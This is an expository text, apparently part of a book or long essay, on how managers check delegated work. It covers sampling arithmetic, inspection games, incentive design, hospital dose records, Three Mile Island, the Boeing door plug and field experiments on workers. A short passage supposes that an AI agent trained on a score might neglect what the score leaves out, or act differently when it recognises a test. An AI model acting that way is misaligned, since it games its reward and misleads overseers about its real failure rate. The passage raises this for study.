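If 5 percent of tasks are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks are all good is 0.95 to the power n. A manager who checks ten tasks therefore has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 59 gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. That takes 299 checks if 1 percent of tasks are faulty and 2,995 if one in a thousand is. Dividing three by the fault rate gives approximately the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance.

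The number of checks she needs hardly depends on the size of the batch, provided the batch is large. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for 10,000 tasks as for 100,000. In a small batch she needs fewer, because each good task she sets aside raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. If five tasks in a batch of 100 are faulty, 45 checks are enough.

Finding one fault takes far fewer checks than finding them all. If 50 tasks in 1,000 are faulty, 59 checks will turn up about three and miss the other 47 or so. The calculation also assumes that the manager recognises every fault she looks at. If she notices only half of them, she needs 119 checks for the same chance of finding one. She also has to choose the files herself, because an assistant who chooses them can keep the faulty ones from her however many she checks.

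A manager who checks 10 percent of tasks can deter shirking and still learn little from the checks for months. If an assistant shirks on 5 percent of tasks, the manager will catch it on an average of one task in 200. The chance of catching it at least once reaches 95 percent only after about 600 tasks.

### Random and scheduled inspections

Many inspections check a lasting condition, such as the cleanliness of a kitchen, and their timing matters as well as their number. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a firm whose quality occasionally switches between high and low. Effort makes high quality more likely but costs the firm money. The public learns the true quality only when a regulator inspects and publishes the result, and a firm with a good reputation earns more.

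If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random at a constant rate, so that an inspection is equally likely every day, however recent the last one was. A firm that knows the date in advance can clean up just before it and relax afterwards. Fixed dates are better if the regulator mainly wants information to act on. Just after an inspection she already knows the firm's quality, so another visit would waste money until she has become uncertain again.

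When she wants both, the best policy starts with a "holiday" of fixed length after each inspection, during which she does not inspect the firm again. When the holiday ends, she inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times, at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues find at least the pure forms of this policy, random and scheduled inspection, in practice. Restaurant hygiene inspectors usually come unannounced, while the US aviation regulator requires certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

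Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator keeps to her policy. Random inspection loses its advantage when Achim and Knoepfle drop this assumption. A delegate who expects an inspection on the first of the month will notice if nobody comes, conclude that the checker has stopped inspecting, and start to shirk. The checker keeps to the schedule to avoid this. If inspections are random, the delegate can't tell whether one was skipped or never due, so the checker can save the cost by skipping it. Achim and Knoepfle agree that random inspection would be cheaper if the checker could commit to it. A fixed Friday check may therefore work better than a promise of surprise visits when nobody holds the manager to her plans.

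Their model also includes reports from the delegate, who knows whether things are in order. While the delegate reports that all is well, the checker inspects periodically and imposes the largest possible fine if she finds a problem. Once the delegate admits a problem, inspections stop and a smaller fine applies until it is fixed. This fine is lower the sooner the delegate admits the problem. Without that discount, a delegate would keep quiet and hope to put things right before the next inspection. The assistant with the locked eleventh file also has to choose between admitting the problem and keeping quiet.

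### What happens to the work nobody checks

Everything so far concerns a delegate with one task, which is either done or not done. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how he moved from such models to ones of employees with several duties. The main step was *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

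In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention among several activities, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Rewarding one activity draws attention away from the rest. They show that the reward for an easily measured activity should be weaker the harder it is to measure the activities that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work well. This requires a worker who will do a reasonable amount without extra pay, unlike the delegate in the inspection game, who would do nothing for a fixed wage.

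They argue that this partly explains why strong performance pay is rarer than simpler theories predict. A freelance writer may earn a fee per word, while a staff reporter on the same paper earns a salary. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality. If someone monitors quality, they may neglect the machines instead.

Checks have the same effect when something depends on them. If the manager counts only the old addresses left in the fifteen files, an assistant with an hour to spare will spend it on a sixteenth file and not on the postcodes. More frequent counting makes this worse. (Checking may also cost the manager some of the assistant's goodwill, a separate effect that psychologists and economists have studied in the laboratory.)

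Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies concern the design of jobs more than the amount of checking. An employer can put easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak incentives, even if the two workers are equally able. She can also restrict private errands during working hours. A salesperson on commission can be left free to run them because he loses sales when he does, but a clerk on a fixed wage whose output nobody can measure needs stricter rules. By the same logic, the pay of people who work from home should depend more on performance.

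### Who checks the checker

A manager who has no time to check can hire someone to do it, but the checker's effort is hidden too. In the inspection game, the assistant shirks on k/L of tasks, where k is the cost of a check and L is the loss that the checker bears. A checker on a fixed salary who bears none of the loss won't check at all unless someone monitors their work.

Alchian and Demsetz proposed giving the person who monitors the team whatever money is left after everyone else has been paid. That person loses income whenever a team member shirks, so they need no supervisor. This works for the owner of a small firm. But a safety regulator or a department head can't keep the money that good supervision saves, and the owners of a large company are mostly shareholders who never see the work.

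*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that paying checkers for each offence they find can fail however much money is available, because several levels of checking can lead to the same number of discoveries. Suppose there are 100 delegates. With a 10 percent check rate, 50 of them shirk and the checker catches five. With a 50 percent rate, only ten shirk and the checker again catches five. The higher rate earns the same reward for five times the work, so the checker chooses the lower one whatever the bonus per discovery, and 40 more people shirk. Economists have since tested other ways to pay auditors in field experiments.

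Achim and Knoepfle note that contracting out all oversight only moves the problem one layer further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same structure for AI agents. If A delegates to B and B passes part of the task to C, B must verify C's work and answer to A for it. A longer chain needs a verification stage at each link. The paper acknowledges that verification can fail.

Checking the checkers can add little work. If a checker examines 10 percent of tasks, a second person re-examines 10 percent of those, and a third does the same again, their combined checks equal 11.1 percent of the number of tasks. The second person can also test the checker without repeating the whole job, by planting a few files with a known error and seeing whether the checker reports them. The last person in the chain still has no supervisor, and in theory the chain can end safely only with someone who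 bears the loss or whose record others can inspect.

### A worker who hands the job to an AI system

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a person in the middle of such a chain. An institution expects a worker to deliver a result. She can do the task herself, hand it to an AI system and pass on the output unchecked, or hand it over and check the output. The AI system has a fixed success rate and no motives of its own. If the worker finds an error, she redoes the task, so delegated work succeeds if the AI system gets it right or if she catches its error and then gets the task right herself.

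In an example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI system 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which gives her effort 0.3 of the weight she gives it. A worker who cannot spot any of the system's errors, and for whom the task takes 1.5 in effort, saves that 1.5 by delegating. Delegating also lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces her expected payoff by 1.4. She gains 0.1 overall, so she delegates without checking. The institution loses 2.6 from the extra failures and gains only 0.45 from her saved effort.

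A colleague who has the same costs but is good at spotting errors behaves differently. If the amount of checking that is worthwhile for her catches 60 percent of the system's errors, delegated work succeeds about 81 percent of the time, more often than she or the system succeeds alone. The institution gains from giving her the AI system but loses from giving it to the first worker, although both made the best choice for themselves.

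A better AI system can lead to worse results. Suppose a worker who cannot spot the system's errors succeeds 75 percent of the time on her own, while the system succeeds 65 percent of the time. Delegating would save her effort worth 1, but she would lose 1.4 from the ten-point drop in success, so she does the task herself. If the system improves to 70 percent, the drop is only five points and she loses 0.7, so she delegates, and her success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. Training can also lower the success rate if it makes a worker just good enough at checking to start delegating but not good enough to make up for the system's errors.

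These switches are sudden because the model assumes that a worker who gains from delegating part of the work gains more from delegating all of it. When Huang and colleagues added a growing penalty for heavy delegation, workers switched gradually, though the main pattern remained. They also found that when workers are paid for visible checking, more of them check and fewer get worse results, and that workers who overrate the AI system delegate too much.

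Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases, and the AI system alone did so in 36.8 percent. Using the system, the clinician did so in 39.5 percent and took about two-thirds as long as when working alone. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the system's errors. The drop from 44.7 to 39.5 percent amounts to two X-rays, and Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of the model.

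### Motives and machines

Huang and colleagues' worker responds to incentives, as does any manager deciding whether to check a machine, but a machine with a fixed failure rate does not. The inspection game no longer applies, because neither checks nor penalties change how often the machine fails. If a check costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, the manager should check every task when the machine fails on more than 5 percent of them. This break-even rate is the same as the rate at which a calculating assistant would shirk in the inspection game. If the machine fails on only 2 percent of tasks, checking everything costs more than the faults do, and the manager needs only enough random checks to notice if the rate rises.

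Even if penalties have no effect on an AI agent, they can still affect the company that runs it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes automatic contracts that withhold payment until the delegator, or an authorised third party, confirms the result, so the company has money at stake.

The multitask problem can also arise when AI systems are trained. A developer who trains a system to maximise a score rewards whatever raises it, including neglect of everything the score leaves out. Unpredictable checks may also matter, because if an AI agent works differently in situations that resemble a test, checks it can recognise will give the wrong failure rate, as announced inspections do for a restaurant. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents behave this way, since economic theory covers only what would follow if they did.

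The sampling arithmetic applies to both people and machines, as long as the manager picks at random from all the work. Random selection matters more with software, because a system that misreads one contract of a certain kind may misread every contract of that kind. Fifty-nine checks on one client's files could find no errors while another client's files are all wrong. When the supplier installs a new version, the old checks no longer show how often the system fails.

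## Orders and outcomes in records and accident reports

Measuring how often orders fail requires a record of each order and a record of what people then did. Few workplaces keep both. Hospitals do for drugs, and researchers have assembled similar pairs of records from film of emergency rooms and from the published orders of American presidents. Accident reports cover far fewer orders but in much more detail, including which gauges an operator could see from his usual place.

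### Doses ordered and doses given

A patient who spends days in a hospital bed can develop a blood clot in a leg vein, and the clot can kill if it travels to the lungs. Doctors therefore order regular injections of a drug that prevents clots, usually heparin or the related drug enoxaparin. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, the doctor enters the order in a computer, a pharmacist checks it, and it appears on an electronic list for the nurses. A nurse records whether the patient received each scheduled dose and, if not, why.

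*Patterns of Non-Administration of Ordered Doses of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis* (Shermock, Lau and colleagues, 2013) compared doctors' orders with nurses' entries for seven months of 2007 and 2008. Patients did not receive 12,239 of the 103,160 doses ordered, or 11.9 percent. A smaller study at another hospital had found a rate of about 10 percent. These orders were in writing and had reached the right list, so most of the failures must have happened later, between the nurse and the patient.

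Across the hospital's 29 floors, the share of doses that patients missed ranged from 5.4 to 26.9 percent. General medicine floors had the ten highest rates. The rate also varied by drug. Patients missed 15 percent of heparin doses ordered every twelve hours but only 5 percent of enoxaparin doses on the same schedule, so the number of injections a day cannot explain the difference.

About 20 percent of patients missed two or more doses, and they accounted for 82 percent of all missed doses. If each dose had an independent 11.9 percent chance of being missed, a patient with ten ordered doses, about the average, would have a 28 percent chance of receiving them all. The actual share of patients who received every dose was 59 percent, partly because many had fewer than ten ordered and partly because missed doses were concentrated in the same patients. One dose often failed for the same reason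 as the last, so multiplying probabilities, as with the fifteen files, underestimates how many of this hospital's patients received every dose.

Comparisons between groups can be misleading even with 100,000 records. Black patients missed a larger share of their doses than white patients, about 14 percent compared with 11. But they were more likely to be on the medicine floors, where everybody missed more, and on those floors they missed a smaller share than white patients, 17 percent compared with 19. A manager who ranks two assistants by their unfinished tasks can be misled in the same way if one gets harder tasks.

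### What the nurse's entry leaves out

The nurses recorded 59 percent of the missed doses as refusals by the patient or the family. The office example has no equivalent of a patient who can refuse. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, and a nurse who respects a refusal has done her job even though the order was not carried out. A hospital that gave every ordered dose would probably be overriding some patients' refusals. Nurses also have to delay some doses, for instance just before surgery.

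A refusal can also depend on what the nurse tells the patient. Lau, Shaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of two distinct web-based education tools for bedside nurses*, write that some nurses decide for themselves whether a patient needs the drug, or let patients refuse it without explaining the danger of clots. The same entry can appear in the record of a patient who has weighed the risks, so records are more reliable for counting missed doses than for explaining them.

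Shermock and colleagues relied on nurses' own entries, so a dose that a nurse recorded as given but never injected would count as given. The true share of missed doses may therefore be higher than 11.9 percent. The figure is still more credible than most reports, because nurses had little to gain by inventing failures.

The hospital could have overlooked the problem for years, because it scored well on quality measures based only on whether doctors prescribed the drugs. Haut, Aboagye and colleagues (2018) say in *Effect of Real-time Patient-Centered Education Bundle on Administration of Venous Thromboembolism Prevention* that they found the missed doses only because they were trying to eliminate all preventable clots.

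### Following up each missed dose

The hospital first tried training. Lau and colleagues randomly assigned 21 floors, with 933 nurses, to one of two online courses about clots. One course used narrated slides, and the other took nurses through scenarios and corrected their choices. The share of doses missed fell from 12.4 to 11.1 percent overall. The interactive course seemed to do slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Because the trial had no untrained group, the overall fall is only a before-and-after comparison.

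Refusals were the largest cause of missed doses, but training did little to reduce them. They went from 6.4 to 5.9 percent of doses, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while doses missed for other reasons fell from 4.1 to 3.4 percent. The gap between floors did not narrow either. Rates ranged from 3.2 percent on the best floor to 32.7 percent on the worst before the course, and from 3.7 to 35.2 percent afterwards.

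Haut and colleagues then tested following up on individual missed doses. When a nurse on one of four units recorded a missed dose, the computer paged and emailed a health educator, who worked on the project half-time. She asked the nurse what had happened. If the patient had refused, she visited the patient and offered a conversation, a leaflet or a ten-minute video about clots. If the nurse had left out the dose for no medical reason, the educator explained why it mattered. If the doctor had noted a reason against the drug but left the order standing, she asked the doctor to resolve the conflict. She typically spent two minutes with a nurse and ten with a patient.

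On the four units, missed doses fell from 9.1 percent in the six months before the alerts began to 5.6 percent in the nine months after. On twelve other units that carried on as usual, the rate fell only from 13.6 to 13.3 percent. Refusals also fell this time, from 5.9 to 3.4 percent on the units with alerts.

The comparison units make it unlikely that a hospital-wide change caused the fall. But Haut and colleagues picked the four units for convenience, not at random, and those units were already missing fewer doses. Their staff may also have been more ready to improve. The monthly figures show no sharp change before the alerts started, which counts against the idea that these units were improving anyway. Still, only random assignment could have ruled out such differences.

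The educator also reached only a minority of her intended patients. Of 726 hospital stays with a missed dose, 272 led to a visit or a talk with the nurse. Some patients had gone home before she arrived, some were off the floor, and some missed doses happened when she was off duty. In 111 cases a doctor had ordered the nurses to stop the drug, so there was nothing to correct. Haut and colleagues think that reaching everyone would have had a larger effect. Part of the effect may also have come from nurses knowing that someone would ask, which would not require a visit every time. The trial cannot separate this from the effect of the visits and talks.

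Following up only the failures appears to have saved a great deal of work. In an earlier programme at another hospital, a pharmacist spent about an hour teaching each patient who had an order for the drugs, and missed doses fell from 10.1 to 5.6 percent. The alerts achieved a similar rate of missed doses but took only half of one person's working week. The two hospitals differ too much for an exact comparison, but the saving is plausible because missed doses were clustered.

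This kind of follow-up still depends on the delegate to report the failure. The alert went out only when a nurse recorded a missed dose, so a nurse who found the calls tiresome could have stopped them by recording the dose as given. Haut and colleagues give no sign that anyone did this, but they took their results from the same record, where false entries would have looked like an improvement. Clot rates provide a separate check. The share of patients with a clot fell from 0.30 to 0.18 percent on the units with alerts and from 0.24 to 0.20 percent on the others. The fall was larger on the alert units, as one would expect if more doses were given, but it amounts to about seven patients before and six after, far too few to show whether the recorded improvement was real.

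### Orders spoken in an emergency

When an injured patient arrives in an emergency room, nobody has time to type orders, so a team leader calls them out to a crowd of doctors and nurses, who act on them at once or fail to. Medical teams have borrowed closed-loop communication from aviation, in which the person who takes an order repeats it, as Patton required. Despite the name, repeating an order confirms only that somebody heard it.

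*Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, 2017) examined videos of 89 emergencies at a children's trauma centre. Two reviewers found 387 spoken orders and timed how long each took to complete. Of these orders, 96 percent were audible, but only 33 percent were directed to a particular person and 26 percent were closed-loop. Orders took 3.85 minutes to complete on average, and the closed-loop ones were completed 3.6 times sooner than the rest.

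The 3.6 is a hazard ratio, which compares rates of completion. Among orders still waiting at any given moment, a closed-loop order was 3.6 times as likely as an open-loop one to be finished in the next instant. If both rates were constant and open-loop orders took 3.6 minutes on average, closed-loop orders would take one minute. Real rates change over time, so the ratio doesn't translate exactly into minutes. The estimate is also quite uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.5 to 5.3.

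The films do not show that saying orders back makes teams three or four times faster, because nobody decided at random which orders the team would repeat. A nurse standing next to the patient with empty hands can answer and act immediately, while someone busy with another task may do neither. Short, simple orders are probably easier to repeat and quicker to carry out, and a leader who gives clear orders may get more replies and faster work. Any of these would produce a ratio above one even if repetition had no effect. Repeating an order may well help, since it tells the leader that a particular person has taken on the job. To measure how much, researchers would have to assign the habit to some teams and not to others. The films also provided timings but no evidence that repetition made the work more accurate.

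*Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows that an order can get a reply even when it contains little information. An observer within five feet of the team leader in an adult emergency department in Milwaukee noted 186 orders over 23 months, 165 for drugs and 21 for blood. Ryan and colleagues called a drug order complete if it gave the drug's name, the dose and the route into the body, such as a vein or a muscle, and only 14 percent of the drug orders did. A complete blood order had to give the blood type and specify whole blood or packed red cells. None of the blood orders included both details, and more than half included neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood."

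Yet team members repeated back 74 percent of the drug orders and 62 percent of the blood orders. Repeating "Hang a unit of blood" confirms the words but still doesn't specify the blood type. It helps only if the person repeating the order notices that the type is missing and asks. Ryan and colleagues began their study after a young woman with O-negative blood was given O-positive blood on an incomplete order, a mistake that can endanger later pregnancies.

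Incomplete orders did not usually end that way. Teams often assume that a drug goes into a vein, and 58 percent of the drug orders were complete if orders did not have to state the route. The observer counted some orders as inaudible because a pharmacist brought a drug that the observer had not heard anyone request, so somebody had evidently understood the order. No further serious harm became known during the study period, but the observer recorded what people said and not which drugs the patients got, so the study gives no error rate.

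The share of closed-loop orders was 26 percent in the films and about 70 percent in Milwaukee, which is too wide a gap to support a general figure. One team treated children and the other adults, the film study covered every kind of order, and Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition as closing the loop. They also used a convenience sample, made up of the cases their observer could attend.

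### Presidential orders and published rules

The most quoted complaint about unexecuted orders comes from President Harry Truman. Before the 1952 election, he would tap his desk and predict that General Dwight Eisenhower would sit there and say, "'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." He added, "Poor Ike -- it won't be a bit like the Army." The political scientist Richard Neustadt reported the remarks in *Presidential Power* (1960), and Bloomberg View's *The 1960 Book That Explains Why Trump Is a Failure* (2017) reprints the passage.

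Neustadt thought events had proved Truman right. In an excerpt posted in 2012 as *How powerful is the presidency?*, he quotes an Eisenhower aide speaking in 1958. The aide said the president still expected a decision to be the end of the matter, and reacted with "shocked surprise" when it came back "undone or done wrong". Neustadt concluded that presidents get results by persuading people and seldom by command alone.

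The management writer Peter Drucker drew a different lesson. In *Testing the decision against results*, a passage posted online in 2017, he gives a cruder version of the remark and places it after the election. He argues that generals have no more authority than presidents, but that armies learned long ago that most orders come to nothing and so organised ways to check. He considered going to look the only reliable way, and thought the reports a president mostly has were little help. His advice is close to what Patton told his commanders about visiting the front.

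Neither the joke nor the lessons are strong evidence. The Bloomberg View columnist Jonathan Bernstein points out that getting things done in the military is more complicated and more political than Neustadt understood. Eisenhower's private papers, unavailable to scholars until the 1970s, also changed his reputation. According to Greenstein (2010), in *Standing Neustadt on His Head*, they almost reverse the picture of a general baffled by politics. Eisenhower often worked through a chain of delegates to hide his involvement. In March 1954, for instance, he asked his Treasury secretary to ask a Texas oil magnate to pressure Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

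Kennedy (2014), in *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen*, measured how often ten agencies responded to executive orders, the written directives a president uses to instruct federal agencies. He counted an agency as responding if it published a final regulation that cited the order as part of its authority. In a later summary, Kennedy gives the years studied as 1989 to 2011 and the baseline chance of a response as slightly under 2.5 percent.

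That number mostly reflects what Kennedy counted, so it is weak evidence that presidents are all but powerless. Many executive orders do not call for a regulation. An order that sets up a temporary advisory committee, for example, can succeed without one. Agencies can also comply by changing their internal instructions or their spending. Kennedy also tracked each order across several agencies and treated whether an agency was named in the order as a variable, so the baseline seems to include agencies that the order did not mention. If those agencies issued no regulation, that was not a failure to carry out the order.

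The rate rises steeply as the order becomes more specific. The predicted chance of a response is about 8.5 percent if the president names the agency, about 35 percent if the order asks for a formal rule, and over 67 percent if it does both. The last figure is the most informative, because a published rule is the right test for those orders. It still leaves almost a third without the rule that the president had asked a named agency to make. The figure could understate compliance, because some agencies may have published a rule that didn't cite the order, or overstate it, because a published rule doesn't guarantee that anyone's conduct changed.

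The pattern agrees with Patton's demand for exact orders, though presidents may also write their most specific orders when they already expect the agency to cooperate. Kennedy also found that agencies responded less when their heads were politically further from the president and when political appointees made up more of the staff. The result for appointees is awkward for presidents, who appoint loyal people to get their way. Kennedy suggests that agencies with more appointees may be less competently managed, but he did not test this and calls it speculation. Neither an agency's complexity nor its overall political leaning made a noticeable difference.

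Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, examined whether it matters who drafts an order. They studied 103 orders from 1988 to 2004, again counting a final rule as a response. Drafting an order centrally, without the agency that would have to carry it out, had little effect by itself. But agencies whose legal structure shields them from presidential control were less responsive than other agencies to orders drafted without them. Specific orders were again more likely to get a response, as were orders to agencies with the capacity to comply. Like the officials in Oakland, a president often needs the consent of people with their own goals, and some of them can more easily withhold it.

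### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Statistics like these show how often an order failed, but seldom what the people involved believed at the time. The inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania reconstructed those beliefs almost second by second. The fullest account of the sequence of events is *Three Mile Island*, Rogovin and Frampton's report to the NRC, which draws on computer output, automatic recordings, logs and the operators' statements. Rogovin and Frampton put their own inferences in square brackets and warn that the data often support other interpretations.

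At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down a second later. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure in its cooling system rose. After three seconds a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have. After eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. By the thirteenth second, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the power that held it open, and a light in the control room indicated that the power had been cut. But the valve stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

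The October 1979 report of the President's Commission that investigated the accident agrees with Rogovin and Frampton that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The plant had installed the light to inform operators about the valve after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

The operators had other evidence, which accumulated over the first half hour. The table follows Rogovin and Frampton's chronology.

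| Time after the turbine stopped | Sign of an open valve | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Alarm for a hot pipe behind the valve | The alarm panel was hard to see from the usual position, and the valve had just been open anyway |
| About 3½ minutes | The tank that collects the valve's steam began to overflow | Its gauges were behind the main control panels |
| 15 minutes | A safety disk on the tank burst | The same gauges showed it |
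| 25 and 27 minutes | Printouts put the pipe at about 285°F | The operators blamed a leak they already knew about |
| About 30 minutes | Water in the building's sump reached the top of its meter | An operator noticed, and colleagues agreed to switch off the sump pumps |

Each sign had a harmless explanation. The relief valve, or a safety valve next to it, had leaked for some time before the accident, so a warm pipe and a warm tank were normal at this plant, and the operators had in effect learned to ignore the best evidence they had. Rogovin and Frampton judge that by about 25 minutes into the accident, the signs together were enough to show that the valve was open. Between 30 and 40 minutes, the operators seem to have walked behind the panels and read the gauges there, but they did not recognise what the readings meant.

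More information might not have helped. Alarms were arriving at over 100 a minute, but the printer that listed them could print only 15 a minute, so ten minutes of alarms would take more than an hour to print. The operators could bring the printer up to date only by erasing the alarms still waiting, and when they did, they lost nearly an hour and a half of data.

Two instruments in plain view also gave conflicting signs. The pressure was falling, which suggested that water was escaping. But the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure, was rising, which suggested that the system had too much water. Steam bubbles elsewhere in the system were pushing water into that tank. The operators had been trained above all not to let it fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The President's Commission blamed equipment failures and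 poor training as well as the operators' decisions, which turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident.

The relief valve never closed as ordered, and the leak lasted about two hours and twenty minutes, until operators closed a second valve in the same line. Rogovin and Frampton give the time of that closure as 2.3 hours, and btw.media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability* gives it as two hours and twenty-two minutes.

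A light that shows a valve's true position does not help if nobody notices it, as happened in the same control room. Two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators should have been open whenever the plant was running, but somebody had closed them, and nobody knows when. A light correctly showed that they were closed, but the operators did not notice it for eight minutes. They saw that water was slow to arrive and thought the cause was other valves, which seemed to be opening slowly. Position sensors can also be wrong, as a misadjusted position switch showed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey.

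### The Boeing door plug

The operators at Three Mile Island had too many signals, but the problem at a Boeing factory in 2023 was the lack of a record. On 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The plug fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its final report in 2025 that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since before Boeing delivered the plane.

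Workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's crew could replace damaged rivets beside it. The crew replaced the rivets as ordered. But opening the plug required removing its bolts, and nobody made the written record that Boeing's procedure required for the removal. Without that record, the factory's system did not list the inspection that would have followed once workers put the parts back. Someone closed the plug without the bolts, and other workers fitted the cabin wall over it. A photograph that Boeing employees exchanged at the time shows the closed plug with bolts missing.

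The Safety Board traced the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in recording removed parts. It also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, for not making Boeing correct repeated breaches of that process.

A supervisor who relied on the factory's records would have found them in order, because they look the same whether nobody opened the plug or someone opened it without creating a removal record. The hospital's drug record, by contrast, lists every scheduled dose in advance and requires an entry for each, so a gap is visible. Opening the plug was an unplanned step in another job, and nobody had set up an entry for it in advance. To detect the omission, someone had to look at the plug itself or compare the parts list with the aircraft before the wall panel went on.

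### Why accidents cannot give a failure rate

Investigators study a stuck valve or a missing bolt because an accident or near miss followed. They don't study the valves that closed or the undocumented repairs after which workers put every bolt back. An accident report can therefore show that a failure is possible and how it went unnoticed, but not how common it is.

Accident reports are a weak guide to which failures are dangerous. Suppose investigators find that a work record was missing in eight of ten accidents. If eight of every ten planes that land safely also have a missing record, this pattern gives no reason to think the missing records caused the accidents. The rate among safe flights has to come from another source, such as an audit of planes picked at random.

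Knowing the outcome further distorts a reader's view of an accident. A reader of the Three Mile Island chronology already knows that the valve is open, so the hot pipe looks like a clue. The operators were facing hundreds of alarms, the pipe was usually warm, and the valve nearly always closed. Renberger's count of how rarely such valves stuck shows how reasonable it was to assume at first that this one had closed, which nobody could have worked out from the accident alone. Hospitals routinely collect the data needed to calculate a failure rate, because nurses record the doses they give as well as the ones they miss.

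## Field experiments on checking workers

Haut and colleagues picked their four hospital units for convenience, which left some doubt about whether the alerts caused the fall in missed doses. Researchers can remove that doubt with a field experiment, in which they randomly choose which workers in a real organisation get a new kind of checking.

### Call-centre workers who cheat and those who do not

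The delegate in the inspection game shirks whenever it is advantageous. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, call such people "rational cheaters" and tested how common they are among call centre staff. They varied how much the employer monitored employees and observed how much the employees cheated. A significant fraction cheated more when monitoring fell, as the theory predicts, but many others did not respond.

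Theory therefore predicts the behaviour of some employees fairly well and others poorly, which makes it harder to decide how often to check. Suppose 30 employees in 100 would cheat if checks became rare. The employer has to check often enough to deter those 30, but she does not know who they are, so most of the checks will fall on the other 70, who would have behaved the same without them.

### Cameras and daily pay in Indian schools

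Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation in Rajasthan, India, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays away. In August 2003, 44 percent of the teachers were absent, although Seva Mandir berated frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them. It then gave cameras to 57 randomly selected schools, in a trial evaluated in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011). A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each photograph with a date and time that teachers could not alter. The day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

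The cameras came with a new pay scheme. A teacher earned 500 rupees for a month with ten or fewer days of attendance, and 50 rupees for each day beyond the tenth. A teacher who attended for 20 days therefore earned 1,000 rupees, the flat monthly wage in the 56 comparison schools.

A separate team visited every school once a month without warning and did not pass its findings to Seva Mandir. Over 30 months, it found 21 percent of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42 percent in the comparison schools. Almost a quarter of teachers in the comparison schools were absent more than half the time, while every teacher in the camera schools was present for at least half the visits.

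The visits also showed how often teachers fooled the cameras. Visit and camera records agreed on 80 percent of the 1,337 days that had both. On another 13 percent, the school was open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. The most suspicious pattern, a teacher missing at midday but photographed before and after, occurred on only 4 percent of days.

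### Was it the cameras or the money?

The programme gave Seva Mandir a daily record of teachers' attendance and also tied their pay to it. A third group of schools with cameras and a flat wage would have separated the effects of these two changes, but this was not feasible. Duflo and colleagues used a quirk in the pay scheme instead.

A teacher who has been ill may have attended only five of the first 21 working days in a 26-day month. Even if he comes in on all five remaining days, he will reach only ten and earn the same 500 rupees as if he stayed at home. The camera still records his absences, but they no longer reduce his pay. On the first day of the next month, each day counts towards the bonus again. Teachers in this position became more likely to turn up when the month changed. Teachers who had already passed ten days, and so had been earning 50 rupees a day, showed no such jump. The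 cameras worked the same way throughout for both groups, so money explains the difference better than monitoring does.

Duflo and colleagues then estimated how much of the improvement came from money. They fitted a mathematical model of a teacher's daily decision to the records from the camera schools and used it to predict attendance without a bonus. One of their preferred versions predicted 12.9 days of work a month. That matches the average in the comparison schools, which had neither cameras nor bonuses, while teachers in the camera schools averaged 17.2 days. On this estimate, the entire improvement came from the bonus, and cameras alone would have had no effect.

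The exact match is less impressive than it looks, because fit to the comparison schools is part of the reason for preferring some versions of the model over others. The simplest version predicted 1.3 days, and several others were also far off. A later change in the pay rules provided a new test. The preferred versions predicted that teachers would work between 17.8 and 20.2 days a month under the new rules. Teachers worked 17.4 days, which was close to the lowest prediction but below all of them.

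Cameras alone might still be enough to improve attendance in a firm that dismisses absentees. Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the trial, not even teachers who missed nearly a whole month, so teachers recorded as absent risked little beyond losing the bonus. The bonus also needed the cameras, or some other record that teachers could not falsify, because otherwise Seva Mandir would have been paying for the days that teachers said they had worked.

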